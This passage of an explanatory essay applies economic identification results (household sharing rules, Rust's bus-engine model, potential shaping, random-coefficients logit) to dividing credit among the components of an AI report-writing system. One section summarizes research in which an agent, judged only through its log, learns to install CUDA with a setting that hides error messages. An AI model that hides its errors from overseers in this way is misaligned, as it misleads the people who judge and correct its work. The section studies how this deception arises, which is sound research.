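Blundell, Chiappori and colleagues (2006) tested similar restrictions using data on the working hours of childless married couples in the UK, where men's and women's wages had changed greatly over two decades. They rejected the model of a single decision-maker but not the collective model. This supports treating a household as two people with separate preferences, but it doesn't identify what each person's preferences are.

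### A good that only one person consumes

An *exclusive good* is one that only one member of the household consumes. If Anna alone uses a season ticket, the substitution of utilities above no longer works. Ben's new utility, U_B − εU_A, would fall whenever Anna had more use of the ticket, but by assumption he doesn't care about it. If each member has an exclusive good, this exclusion restriction rules out mixing the two utilities.

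When consumption is private, household spending on an exclusive good is not enough by itself to recover a member's preferences. If 10 percent of the budget always goes on Anna's clothes, she might receive half the budget and spend a fifth of it on clothes, or receive a quarter and spend two fifths. It helps to see how her purchases respond to circumstances that can affect her only by changing her share.

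Chiappori originally applied this approach to labor supply, with each person's leisure as the exclusive good. Let y be the household's income apart from wages, and let ρ be the part of it that goes to Anna. Her leisure depends on her wage and on ρ, and Ben's depends on his wage and on y − ρ. Economists observe how much each of them works, but not how they divide the money or what each consumes.

The derivation is easiest with a *distribution factor*, which is anything that affects the couple's relative influence without affecting their preferences or budget. Divorce law is a common example. Suppose we observe the following changes in weekly leisure:

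| Change | Anna's leisure | Ben's leisure |
|---|---|---|
| Household receives an extra $100 a week | +2 hours | +1 hour |
| Divorce law becomes more favorable to Anna | +1 hour | −0.75 hours |

The new law has the same effect on Anna as a $50 rise in household income, and the same effect on Ben as a $75 fall. Let s be the fraction of extra income that goes to Anna, and t the amount the law transfers from Ben to her. Then t = 50s and t = 75(1 − s), which gives s = 0.6 and t = 30. Anna receives 60 cents of each extra dollar, and the law moves $30 a week from Ben to her. We don't need to know how much either of them values leisure, because that cancels when we compare two changes in the same person's leisure.

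Chiappori's result needs no distribution factor. Ben's wage affects Anna's leisure only through her share, and her wage affects his in the same way. Except in special cases, the result follows from these responses and the requirement that they all come from a single sharing rule.

Chiappori and Ekeland describe a 2002 study by Chiappori, Bernard Fortin and Guy Lacroix that used two such factors from real data, divorce legislation and the local ratio of men to women. Where these were more favorable to women, wives worked less and husbands worked more, as the model predicts if these factors shift income toward wives. The weak point is the exclusion restriction, because a place's divorce laws may reflect local attitudes to work and marriage that could also affect how much people want to work.

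### What remains unknown

We can work out from the example how Anna's share changes, but not how large it is. Suppose Anna receives $100 a week less than an economist thinks, but also needs $100 less consumption to reach any given level of satisfaction, while Ben receives and needs $100 more. Their working hours and the household's purchases will be the same as if the economist were right. The sharing rule is therefore identified only up to an additive constant. If there are several goods that both consume, the constant can vary with the prices of those goods.

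Chiappori and Ekeland call this ambiguity "welfare irrelevant". A tax reform that benefits Anna under one value of the constant benefits her under every value, because her preferences shift along with her share. The constant therefore doesn't affect who gains or loses, but measuring poverty requires knowing the level of her share. An economist who sets the constant to zero for convenience could wrongly classify Anna as poor or not poor.

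*The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior* (Chiappori and Ekeland, 2009), the published version, gives the general condition that for each member there must be at least one good that the member does not consume. In a couple, this means that each member has at least one exclusive good, which only they consume. In a larger household, the condition is weaker than requiring exclusive goods, since a good that one member doesn't use may still have several users. When the condition holds, what matters for welfare is generically identified. With shared goods, for example, exceptions occur only if µ satisfies a particular differential equation, which would no longer hold after an arbitrarily small change in how influence depends on prices.

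Assuming a specific formula for preferences can hide the fact that behavior does not identify them. Chiappori and Ekeland discuss a labor-supply model with Cobb-Douglas preferences, a formula built from logarithms, and Pareto weights that depend on wages in a simple way. The model appears to have more equations than it needs to determine its parameters, leaving some for testing. Yet a continuum of other preferences and weights would produce exactly the same behavior. The estimates are unique only because the economist chose the formula, and a perfect fit would not be evidence for that choice.

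### Bounds on each person's share

If the level of a share can't be determined exactly, it may still be possible to narrow the range of values it could take. *Sharing Rule Identification for General Collective Consumption Models* (Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, 2015) does this with revealed preference. Someone who chooses one bundle of goods when another was affordable prefers the first, and should not choose the second when the first is affordable.

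The method starts from the couple's purchases today and uses two other bundles, X and Y, that the couple would buy at other prices and incomes. If the couple would buy X when they could have afforded today's purchases and Y together, and would buy Y when they could have afforded today's purchases and X together, then one member prefers X to today's purchases and the other prefers Y.

Now suppose the couple have $1,000, and at today's prices X would cost $520 and Y $530. The member who prefers X must have a share below $520, or they could have bought X. The other member's share must likewise be below $530. Since the shares add up to $1,000, the first member's share is between $470 and $520 and the second's is between $480 and $530. We can calculate these ranges without knowing which goods are private or shared. Knowing who consumes certain goods can narrow the ranges and show which one belongs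 to whom.

Cherchye and colleagues applied the method to childless working couples in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running US survey, for 1999 to 2009. For more than three quarters of the couples, the upper and lower bounds on a person's share were less than five percentage points apart. About 11 percent of the couples were below the poverty line for a two-person household, but between 16 and 20 percent of the individuals were below the line for one person. In this case, the bounds are enough to show that counting poor households misses many poor people, even though they don't give each person's exact share.

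Part of this precision comes from estimating a complete demand function, which predicts what couples would buy at prices and incomes nobody observed. If the estimated function is wrong, the true share may lie outside the bounds.

### Checking the answer inside the household

In *Children's Resources in Collective Households*, Dunbar, Lewbel and Pendakur (2013) recover the level of each share by adding an assumption about how similar people's preferences are. They use data from Malawi on how spending on each family member's clothing varies with income and family size.

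One version of the method works as follows. Let η be a person's share of the household's private spending and x the logarithm of that spending. Assume that the fraction of their own money a person spends on clothing is a + b(x + log η), a straight line in the logarithm of their budget. As a fraction of the household's spending, that person's clothing is then

η·[a + b(x + log η)].

If η doesn't change with total spending, this fraction has slope ηb in x. We can estimate the slope from the survey, but not η or b separately. If we also assume that b is the same for men, women and children, the slopes are proportional to the shares, which must add up to one. Suppose that when a family's spending rises by 10 percent, the fraction spent on the father's clothes falls by 0.08 percentage points, and the fractions spent on the mother's and the children's clothes fall by 0.06 each. The father's share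 is then 0.08/0.20, or 40 percent, and the mother's and the children's shares are 30 percent each.

This result depends on the assumption that the slopes are equal. If the father's b were twice the others', his share calculated from the same figures would be only 25 percent. The method also gives no answer if b is zero. *OLS estimation of the intra household distribution of expenditure*, a 2021 paper, extends the approach with simpler linear estimates. It applied the approach to 12 countries, rejected equal sharing, and found large gaps between men's and women's shares in some of them.

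Economists can rarely check such estimates because they seldom know what each person consumes. *Intrahousehold Resource Allocation and Individual Poverty* (Bargain, Lacroix and Tiberti, 2021) uses a survey from Bangladesh that recorded much of this information. Surveyors spent three full days with each of 1,039 households in 33 districts, weighing the food each person ate. For clothing and other non-food items, they asked the head of the household or whoever made the purchases, and usually checked a male head's answers with a woman in the household. In total, the survey assigned about 70 percent of household consumption to particular people.

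Bargain and colleagues estimated the shares as if they knew only the household's total spending and who received one type of good, and compared the estimates with the recorded shares. When that good was clothing, the model predicted individual resources "reasonably well". Its average shares were reasonable, and it captured how children's shares vary with their age and family size and that boys receive more than girls, although the distributions of estimated and recorded shares did not match completely. Food, rice and protein worked less well than clothing, possibly because many families produce their own food. Even a correctly assigned good may therefore be a poor guide to the rest of a person's consumption.

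They also tested efficiency with two distribution factors: the mother's part of the family's income and her control over spending on education. If the factors matter only through a person's share, the ratio of their effects must be the same for that person's clothing, food, rice and protein. None of the tests rejected this at the 5 percent level. The sample had only about 700 families with children, though, so the tests could have missed a moderate departure from efficiency.

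### Features of a report that only one component can affect

These economists studied families, so their results apply to AI systems only by analogy. The counterpart of an exclusive good would be a feature of the final output that only one component can affect. For the retriever in the running example, it might be the citation list at the end of a report, but only if the system automatically prints every source the retriever delivered. If the writer decides what to cite, both components affect the list.

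Even an exclusive list reveals less about the retriever than leisure does about Anna. Recall that source set B was worth 1 more than source set A when the contributions added. Suppose 0.3 of this comes from readers trusting the sources they see in the list, and 0.7 from better facts in the text. If readers compared two reports with the same text and different lists, about 57 percent would prefer the one that lists B. This would identify the 0.3. The 0.7 would remain mixed with the writer's contribution, and a retriever trained on the list alone would learn to find sources that look impressive, whether or not they improve the text. (The comparison is also artificial, because at least one of the lists would not match the text.)

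Anna's leisure reveals more because she divides a single share between leisure and everything else, according to her own preferences. When her share rises, both her leisure and the rest of her consumption change. Nothing similar connects the citation list to the facts in the text. Developers could assume a connection, for instance that sources which improve the list by 0.3 always improve the text by 0.7, much as Dunbar and colleagues assume equal slopes for clothing. To check that assumption, developers would need a record of what the retriever delivered and what the writer did with it, equivalent to the Bangladesh survey.

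An exclusive feature is enough when it contains everything the component contributes. Suppose an image generator adds a picture to a report, and the text stays the same whichever picture it produces. Comparisons between reports that differ only in the picture then identify the picture's value when paired with that text.

The analogy fails more fundamentally because Anna and Ben have their own preferences, which exist before any economist looks at their spending, whereas a component's objective is derived from what the judges want. The running example has only one utility, the readers', and the developers want to know what the retriever should do to raise it. The retriever may have tendencies left over from earlier training, but recovering them would show only how it behaves now. The retriever and the writer also don't bargain over anything, so the sharing rule has no counterpart.

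Efficiency is also much harder to assume for an AI system. Economists can defend the assumption for couples who repeatedly make the same everyday decisions. But a retriever and a writer trained separately may be stuck with a poor combination, like the retriever that chose encyclopedia entries because the writer handled journal articles badly. Developers are trying to reach an efficient combination through training, so they can't assume they already have one when they work out what to train each component to do.

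Distribution factors transfer better than exclusive goods. Suppose the retriever's database receives an update overnight while the writer and its instructions stay the same. The update can affect a report only through the sources the retriever delivers, just as the divorce law affected Ben's leisure only through his share. If readers compare reports on the same questions from before and after the update, their judgments identify how much the update changed system-level utility on average. That is a change in the retriever's local value, not in its part-worth, and it applies only to sources that the update changed. If the developers also revised the writer's instructions that night, the exclusion restriction would fail, and the judgments would no longer be enough to tell which change mattered.

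## Bus engine replacement: separating one stage's payoff from later ones

Some choices pay off mainly later, so they reflect what the chooser expects of the future as well as what the chooser wants now. Economists call the study of these choices *dynamic discrete choice*. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), by John Rust, is the standard example. It analyzes the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher either kept a bus's engine and did routine maintenance or replaced it with a rebuilt one. Rust had about ten years of records on 162 buses and used the data from 104 of those buses to infer what costs would make Zurcher's decisions sensible.

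On average, Zurcher replaced an engine after more than five years and 200,000 miles, but the mileage ranged from 82,400 to 387,300, which no fixed mileage cutoff could explain. Rust assumed that Zurcher also knew things missing from the records, such as a driver's report that the bus was running smoothly or a lack of free service bays. These unrecorded factors correspond to the noise term e in the random-utility model.

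Let x be the engine's mileage, c(x) the monthly running cost at that mileage (including the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down), and RC the cost of a replacement. Zurcher's two options are then worth

keep: −c(x) + e_keep + β·V_keep(x)

replace: −RC − c(0) + e_replace + β·V_replace.

The V terms are the expected value of everything from next month on, assuming Zurcher keeps making the best decisions. The *discount factor* β, between 0 and 1, is the weight that next month's value has today. With Gumbel noise, the choice probabilities follow the same logit formula as before, except that β·V is added to today's payoff.

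So the log-odds of a choice give only the sum of its payoff advantage now and its advantage later. Suppose Zurcher replaces 5 percent of engines a month at 300,000 miles, which makes the log-odds of replacing about −2.9. He may care only about this month and find replacement worse by 2.9. Or he may find it worse by 11 this month but better by 8.1 afterwards, because a new engine keeps costs down for years.

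Rust compared a myopic Zurcher (β = 0) with a forward-looking one (β = 0.9999), assuming running costs rise linearly with mileage. The forward-looking model fit better, with a p-value of 0.03 for the newer buses and 0.05 for the 1975 buses. A later replication, *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, resolved discrepancies in the data processing and got essentially the same p-values.

But the result depends on assuming that costs rise in a straight line with mileage. When Rust let the cost function take any shape, the two models fit exactly equally well. The evidence against myopia is then the size of the costs it implies. In the forward-looking model, an extra 5,000 miles adds $3.75 to a newer bus's monthly costs. Converting the myopic estimates to dollars in the same way gives about $126, or some $7,500 a month at 300,000 miles. Someone who looks only one month ahead would need to face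 costs like that to spend $9,499 on an engine.

The two models predict the same demand for engines at the price Zurcher actually paid, but the myopic model predicts a much stronger response if the price rose or fell.

### What must be assumed to recover today's payoff

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, work out exactly how much is missing. They take a person who chooses among several options in two periods and suppose that the analyst knows every choice probability, as well as how each choice changes the person's circumstances. The analyst must still fix three things:

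- the distribution of the noise
- the discount factor
- the payoffs of one reference option, both its payoff now and its value in the next period, in every circumstance.

Once the analyst fixes these, only one set of payoffs for the other options fits the data, but fixing them differently gives another set that fits just as well.

Fixing the reference option's payoff is usually a harmless normalization in a one-off choice, but in a sequence of choices it is an assumption that can be wrong. Suppose a worn engine fetches less as scrap, but an analyst treats replacement as equally costly at every mileage. Keeping an engine this month lowers its scrap value next month, and the analyst will mistake that loss for part of this month's running cost.

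If the analyst fixes only the noise and the discount factor, the data still determine the value of certain plans. In Zurcher's case, they determine how keeping the engine this month and replacing it next month compares in value with replacing it in both months.

An exclusion restriction can identify the discount factor too. For example, two buses might have the same mileage, but one is due to move to a busier route next month. The move doesn't affect this month's costs, so a myopic manager would treat the buses alike. If Zurcher replaces their engines at different rates, the difference shows how much weight he gives the future. This method still requires an assumption about the noise distribution. Rust assumed that unrecorded circumstances don't carry over from one month to the next, but he found strong evidence against this for the newer buses.

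### Moving a payoff from one component to the next

The same problem arises in a chain of components, but with less data. Zurcher's records include a choice at every stage, whereas readers of a report judge only the total. A total of 4 could mean that the retriever contributed 3 and the writer 1, or that the retriever contributed nothing and the writer 4.

The same reallocation works for all four reports in the running example at once. Each pair of numbers in this table is the retriever's payoff followed by the writer's.

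| Report | One account | Another account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources B, plain | 3, 1 | 0, 4 | 4 |
| Sources B, technical | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 3 |
| Sources A, plain | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 2 |
| Sources A, technical | 1, 2 | 0, 3 | 3 |

Comparing every pair of reports would not tell readers which of the two accounts is correct. Crossing the components doesn't help, because the writer's payoff may depend on both the sources it receives and the style. Any credit taken from the retriever for delivering B can be given to the writer instead, for working with B.

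This kind of reallocation is *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Call the situation before a step s and the situation after it s′, and choose any number Φ(s) for each situation, with Φ = 0 once the run is over. Then replace each payoff R by

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the usual symbol in machine learning for Rust's β. For a run that starts at s₀, passes through s₁ and ends, the new total is

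[r₁ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[r₂ − Φ(s₁)] = r₁ + γr₂ − Φ(s₀).

The amount added at the first stage cancels at the second. In a longer chain, every intermediate Φ cancels in the same way, leaving only Φ(s₀). This term is the same for every report on a given question, so it is another constant that comparisons cannot determine. Setting γ = 1, Φ(B) = −3, Φ(A) = −1 and Φ(s₀) = 0 turns the table's first account into its second.

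Shaping also leaves the best policy (the rule for what to do in each situation) unchanged. It lowers the value of every option in situation s, including later payoffs, by the same Φ(s), so the options keep their order. In both accounts, the best writer uses plain prose for B and technical prose for A. With that writer, B has a local value of 4 and A has a local value of 3.

But a retriever trained only on its own payoff would learn to deliver B under the first account and would be indifferent under the second. A third account fits the judgments just as well. It gives the retriever 0 for B and 3 for A, and adjusts the writer's payoffs so that the totals stay the same. A retriever trained on this account would make the myopic Zurcher's mistake of ignoring what comes next. It would choose A, and the best possible total would fall from 4 to 3.

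### What comparisons of whole and partial runs determine

Skalse and colleagues prove how far this ambiguity extends for various kinds of data, assuming unlimited amounts of each. In one case, judges see a whole *trajectory*, meaning every situation and action in a run, and compare runs by total discounted payoff. The ambiguity remains even though the judges see the intermediate steps, if they report only which run is better.

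| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Exact totals of whole runs | Potential shaping with Φ(s₀) = 0 |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping with the same Φ(s₀) for every start |
| Choices between lotteries over whole runs | The same, plus the scale of the payoffs |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole runs | At least the same, plus the scale |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of runs | Nothing |

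(In every row, the payoffs of steps that the data can't include are also undetermined.)

Asking judges for exact scores would therefore remove the constant but still not determine the division among stages. Comparing parts of runs does determine it, because the parts can be as short as a single step. If judges could compare the retriever's delivery of B with an empty run, 95 percent would prefer the delivery under the first account and 50 percent under the second. This relies on the noise having the assumed logistic form. Without noise, in some settings, any change to the payoffs that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero would also fit the comparisons.

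How much the ambiguity matters depends on how developers use the payoffs. Noisy comparisons of whole runs are enough to find the best policy in the same environment, but noiseless ones may not be. They only rank outcomes, and a ranking doesn't show whether a gamble is worth taking.

Using the payoffs in a new environment can be riskier. Suppose a search returns fresh or stale documents with equal probability, and the analyst sees only how often an agent chooses to search. Payoffs of 2 for fresh documents and 0 for stale ones average 1, as do payoffs of 100 and −98, so the analyst can't tell the two pairs apart. If a better database then returned fresh documents 90 percent of the time, searching would be worth 1.8 under the first pair and 80.2 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that payoffs learned from such behavior can be wrong by any amount wherever the new environment works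 differently. Comparing whole runs avoids this particular problem, because judges can compare a run that found fresh documents with one that found stale ones.

### Judging by summed payoff or by regret

Comparisons of partial runs show how the payoff is divided among stages only if people judge a partial run by the payoffs earned within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt that people judge this way. One of their examples compares two clips. In the first, a car speeds toward a wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first has the higher summed payoff because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

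Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, which is how far each decision falls short of the best one available, counting its expected consequences. They prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify the set of best policies, with or without noise and even if the discount factor is unknown. Comparisons based on summed payoff can fail to identify it in three cases.

Preferences based on summed payoff can fail to reveal the better action when judges make no errors. Suppose a safe action pays 0, and a risky one has an even chance of paying 11 or −10. The risky action is better on average, but it would be worse if the win paid 9 instead of 11. Judges who go by summed payoff rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their answers are the same whichever action is better. Judges who go by regret prefer the risky action when a win pays 11, even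 in a run where it loses, and prefer the safe one when a win pays 9.

Adding a constant to every step's reward can also change the best behavior when runs can differ in length. An agent that loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal should hurry, but if 2 points are added to each step, it gains 1 point per step and should never arrive. Comparisons between clips of equal length come out the same under both rewards, because the change adds the same amount to both clips.

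In the remaining case, clips are a single step long and contain no information about the discount factor. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known uses of preference learning with language models treat each response as a single step.

But regret doesn't recover the stage payoffs. In both accounts in the table, delivering A instead of B has a regret of 1, because the best report that can follow is worth 3 instead of 4. Judges who compared the two deliveries by regret would prefer B 73 percent of the time under either account. Their preferences would show which sources the retriever should deliver, but not how much of the final utility to credit to it. For complete reports on the same question, the two ways of judging give the same preferences if chance plays no part, because a report's regret is then 4 minus its total.

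Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by collecting preferences from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers about a simulated delivery task on a grid of roads. The regret model predicted the preferences better, and training with it led to better policies. But the regret model requires judges to know what the best decision would have been, which is more plausible for a delivery route on a small grid than for a search through an unfamiliar scientific literature.

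### When judges see only part of what happened

So far, comparisons of whole runs have determined the totals, apart from a constant. This can fail if judges care about things they can't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies judges who see only some of what an AI system did, form a belief about the rest, and prefer the run with the higher expected total.

In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards, while a judge reads the log. The agent can install CUDA with a setting that hides error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log looks the same either way, so the judge's preferences reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each is. Suppose the judge considers them equally likely and the average is 5. Both could be worth 5,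 or success with the setting on could be worth 12 and success with it off −2. An agent trained on the second pair of values would learn to hide errors, even though the developers had modeled the judge's beliefs correctly.

Lang and colleagues prove that, apart from adding a constant, a change to the totals leaves every judgment the same exactly when it meets two conditions. It must average to zero under the judge's beliefs, whatever the judge observes, and it must come from adding up payoffs for individual situations. In their notation, these changes make up ker B ∩ im Γ, where the matrix B contains the beliefs and Γ turns payoffs into totals.

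The second condition sometimes removes the ambiguity altogether. In another example, an agent installs Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. If the log doesn't mention NumPy, the agent may have installed it quietly or skipped it. Some changes to the totals would still leave the judge's judgments the same, but no payoffs for individual situations could produce those changes. The judgments therefore determine the totals up to a constant, provided the developers know the judge's beliefs.

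This ambiguity is worse than potential shaping because it can change which policy is best. Training that accounted for the judge's beliefs found the best action in three of four tests with simulated judges, while ordinary preference training found it in none. In the fourth test, ambiguity remained and the agent still hid errors. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, since their theory predicted ambiguity there too.

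Readers of a report don't face this problem if they care only about the text. If they also care whether the retriever checked a quotation against the original, two runs can produce the same text but differ in value, so even the total value would be uncertain before anyone tried to divide it between the components.

### Other discount factors, environments and horizons

Research on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers payoffs from an agent's actions, shows what kinds of additional data can separate the stages. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, start from an agent whose choices follow a logit formula like Zurcher's. They show that, for any values v(s) we assign to the situations, exactly one set of payoffs explains the agent's choices:

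f(s,a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)].

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, λ is the amount of noise, and E averages over what may happen next. With n situations and k actions, there are nk payoffs but only n(k − 1) independent choice probabilities. Rust sorted mileage into 90 bands, so without further assumptions, Zurcher's two options would have 180 payoffs, and his records would give only 90 probabilities. Fixing the payoff of Magnac and Thesmar's reference option in each band leaves 90 unknown payoffs, the same as the number of probabilities.

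A second agent with the same payoffs but a different discount factor can also fill it. In the table, the plain report from B leads the technical report from A by 1 in both accounts when γ = 1. But if the second stage counts half as much, the lead is 1.5 in the first account (3.5 against 2) and 0.5 in the second (2 against 1.5).

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact test for two agents who share the same payoffs but may differ in discount factor, environment or both. Let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the matrices of probabilities with which action a leads from each situation to each other one, for the first agent and the second. For every action, write down the block

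[I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ],

where I is the identity matrix, and stack the blocks. The payoffs are identified up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1. The unknowns are the two agents' values for the n situations, 2n numbers in all, and the constant accounts for the one that no behavior can reveal.

If only the discount factors differ, the test is simpler. We subtract every other action's transition matrix from the first action's and stack the differences, and the stacked matrix must have rank n − 1. In Rust's bus model, keeping an engine leaves it in its mileage band or moves it up, while replacing it gives the same fresh start from any band. The difference between the two matrices has rank 89, so the model, with its 90 bands, passes. If a second manager had Zurcher's costs but a different discount factor, and we knew both factors, we could therefore recover the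 payoffs from both managers' decisions.

In a toy problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), two agents' behavior was compatible with every pair of discount factors, but each pair implied a different set of payoffs, and about 40 percent of these sets did poorly on new tasks. Assuming the wrong kind of discounting is also a risk. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most methods assume a constant discount rate, although extensive behavioral research suggests that people discount the near future more steeply.

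Some payoffs cannot be recovered however many agents we observe. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the situation changes independently of everything else, as the weather does. A bonus for every rainy month, paid whether Zurcher keeps the engine or replaces it, would never alter his decisions. In a report system, the question plays the same role as the weather, because no component can change it.

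Different environments are less useful for a chain of components than these theorems suggest. The theorems assume that a payoff depends on the situation and the action, but not on what the action leads to. That suits Zurcher, who pays for an engine whatever happens to the bus afterwards. Suppose the retriever's database develops a fault, so that half of all requests for B return A. If the retriever earned its payoff for requesting B, requesting B would be worth 1.5 more than requesting A in the first account and 0.5 more in the second, so we could use the fault to tell the accounts apart. But readers gain nothing from sources that never reach the writer. If the payoff depends on the sources that arrive, the difference is 0.5 in both accounts. In that case, no change of environment that keeps the same discount factor can rule out potential shaping.

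Changing the horizon, the number of stages still to come, is more promising. In the last month before a bus company closed, its manager would have no future to consider, so we could infer that month's payoffs directly from the manager's decisions. We could apply those payoffs to earlier months only if they were the same then, and Cao and colleagues give conditions under which payoffs that stay constant over time can be recovered from a finite horizon. A retriever and a writer do different jobs, so we can't learn the retriever's payoffs from the writer's. Developers would have to stop the run after the retriever and ask people to judge the sources it found. Such judgments are also relevant to how many samples a long chain needs, a separate problem from identification.

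## Judges who care about different components

So far, every judge has had the same system-level utility, but real judges may disagree about a particular component. Suppose the retriever can deliver a short, standard or long list of sources, and let x be −1, 0 or 1 accordingly. Half of the judges like extra sources, so each step up in x adds 1 to a report's utility for them. The other half find extra sources distracting, so each step subtracts 1. When the judges compare two reports that are identical except that one has the long list and the other the standard list, 73 percent of those who like extra sources choose the long list, as do 27 percent of those who dislike them, which averages to 50 percent. The other pairs of lengths also split evenly.

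Giving each judge their preferred length instead of the standard list would raise everyone's utility by 1. But a developer would get the same results if nobody cared about sources, and might decide that the retriever isn't worth improving. In the conjoint example, comparing sources within each style revealed an interaction between sources and style that an average of zero had hidden. That doesn't work here, because these judges split evenly over sources in every style.

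### What pairwise judgments leave out

Economists model such differences with the *random-coefficients logit*. Each judge's utility for a report is β·ψ, where ψ lists the report's features and β lists the judge's weights on them. The weights vary across the population according to a distribution f, which the analyst aims to recover. Each judge chooses by the usual logit formula, so the share of judges who prefer one report to another is the logit probability averaged over f.

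Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use a split pool to prove that pairwise judgments don't identify f if each judge answers only once, even with infinitely many judges. Give half of the judges the weights β and the other half −β. If two reports differ in their features by d, and σ is the logistic curve, the share preferring the first report is

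½·σ(β·d) + ½·σ(−β·d) = ½,

because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). The answer is one half for every pair of reports and every β, including zero.

The same cancellation occurs when the split is uneven. If 60 percent of judges have a weight of 1 on sources and 40 percent have −1, about 55 percent choose the long list over the standard one. The figure is the same if 20 percent have a weight of 1 and the other 80 percent don't care about sources, and the two pools also match on every other pair. Yet longer lists would make 40 percent of the judges worse off in the first pool and none in the second.

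Because the logistic curve is almost straight near 50 percent, comparisons between nearly identical reports reveal the average weight but not how widely the weights spread around it. An analyst who assumes that the weights follow a bell curve will usually still get an estimate of the spread, but it will come from the assumed shape, just as the unique Cobb-Douglas estimates for households came from an assumed functional form.

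Pairwise judgments also can't show whether the people who care about one component are the same people who care about another. In one pool, half of the judges might like both extra sources and technical prose, while the rest dislike both. In another, half might like extra sources and dislike technical prose, while the rest have the opposite tastes. If every weight is 1 or −1, every pairwise comparison splits evenly in both pools. A developer offering two versions of the system would need to know which pool the judges came from, because the versions should combine sources and style differently for each.

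### One choice among three reports

If each judge sees all three lengths at once and picks a favorite, a judge with weight w chooses the standard list with probability 1/(1 + e^w + e^(−w)). This probability is the same for w and −w, and it falls as w moves away from zero.

| Weights in the pool | Long list | Standard list | Short list |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Half 1, half −1 | 38% | 24% | 38% |
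| Half 2, half −2 | 44% | 12% | 44% |

A judge chooses the standard list only if they prefer it to both of the others. Judges with strong tastes in either direction rarely do, because one of the others suits them better, so opposite tastes no longer cancel out. A choice among three reports also distinguishes the two pools that differed in how tastes for sources and style go together. If the reports are long and technical, standard, and short and plain, with style coded −1, 0 or 1 like length, the standard report gets 12 percent of choices in the pool where the tastes match and 33 percent in the pool where they conflict.

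The mathematics is simplest when the steps between lengths are small. If each step has size s, the standard list gets approximately

1/3 − s²·E[w²]/9,

where E[w²] is the average squared weight. The shortfall from one third reveals that average, and together with the average weight it gives the spread. With only two options, the corresponding term is zero, because the logistic curve has no curvature at its midpoint.

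One menu still isn't enough to find the whole distribution of weights. The standard list gets 24 percent when judges' weights are 1 and −1, but it would also get 24 percent if 59 percent of judges had a weight of 0 and the rest were split evenly between 2 and −2. Making the steps twice as large separates the two pools, because the standard list then gets 12 percent in the first and 20 percent in the second.

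Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, prove that enough variation of this kind determines the distribution completely, whatever its shape. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem, one choice per judge is enough under four conditions:

- Each judge chooses from at least three options.
- Extreme weights are rare enough that the averages of the weights, their squares, their cubes and so on determine the distribution. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify. The lognormal, which has a heavier tail, does not.
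- The features vary continuously and separately, at least within a small range around a common baseline. Sources and style can't always change together.
- A judge's weights are unrelated to the reports that judge sees.

The theorem also assumes logit noise and a utility that is linear in the features. Fox and colleagues' condition on variation doesn't require the extreme feature values that related proofs use, but a retriever that can only deliver source set A or source set B still doesn't meet the condition. A finite number of possible reports yields only finitely many choice percentages, and these can't determine a distribution of unrestricted shape.

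### A test with mirrored personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated judges, who picked phrases such as "act wild and crazy" according to their personality. Thirty percent of the judges had one personality, 30 percent had its exact opposite, and 40 percent had an unrelated one. Each judge made one choice, from either two or three phrases.

The training method, EM-DPO, infers types of judges without labels for which judge belongs to which type. It estimates the probability that each judge belongs to each type, trains a separate language model for each type on the judges' answers weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. For each personality, the table gives the accuracy of the best resulting model at predicting preferences.

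| Training | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Unrelated personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, pairwise choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Separate DPO models, true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped with the mirrored personalities, as the theory predicts, but the gain was modest and left accuracy far below what training achieved with known types and plenty of data. Some of the gain may be unrelated to identification, because a choice among three options contains more information than a choice between two. A comparison in which more judges made pairwise choices would have helped separate the two explanations.

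### Several answers from the same judge

Developers can also keep using pairwise judgments and ask each judge more than one question. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied comparisons determine a single judge's weights. If someone prefers the long list 73 percent of the time and technical prose 38 percent of the time, their weights are 1 on sources and −0.5 on technical style. The log-odds of each preference give one linear equation in the weights, so each judge must make at least as many different comparisons as there are weights.

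This calculation treats the percentages as known, but each answer is only a yes or a no, so estimating one judge's percentages takes many answers. Realistic reward models also have a very large number of features. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that even a platform with many comparisons may struggle to get repeated ones from any one user.

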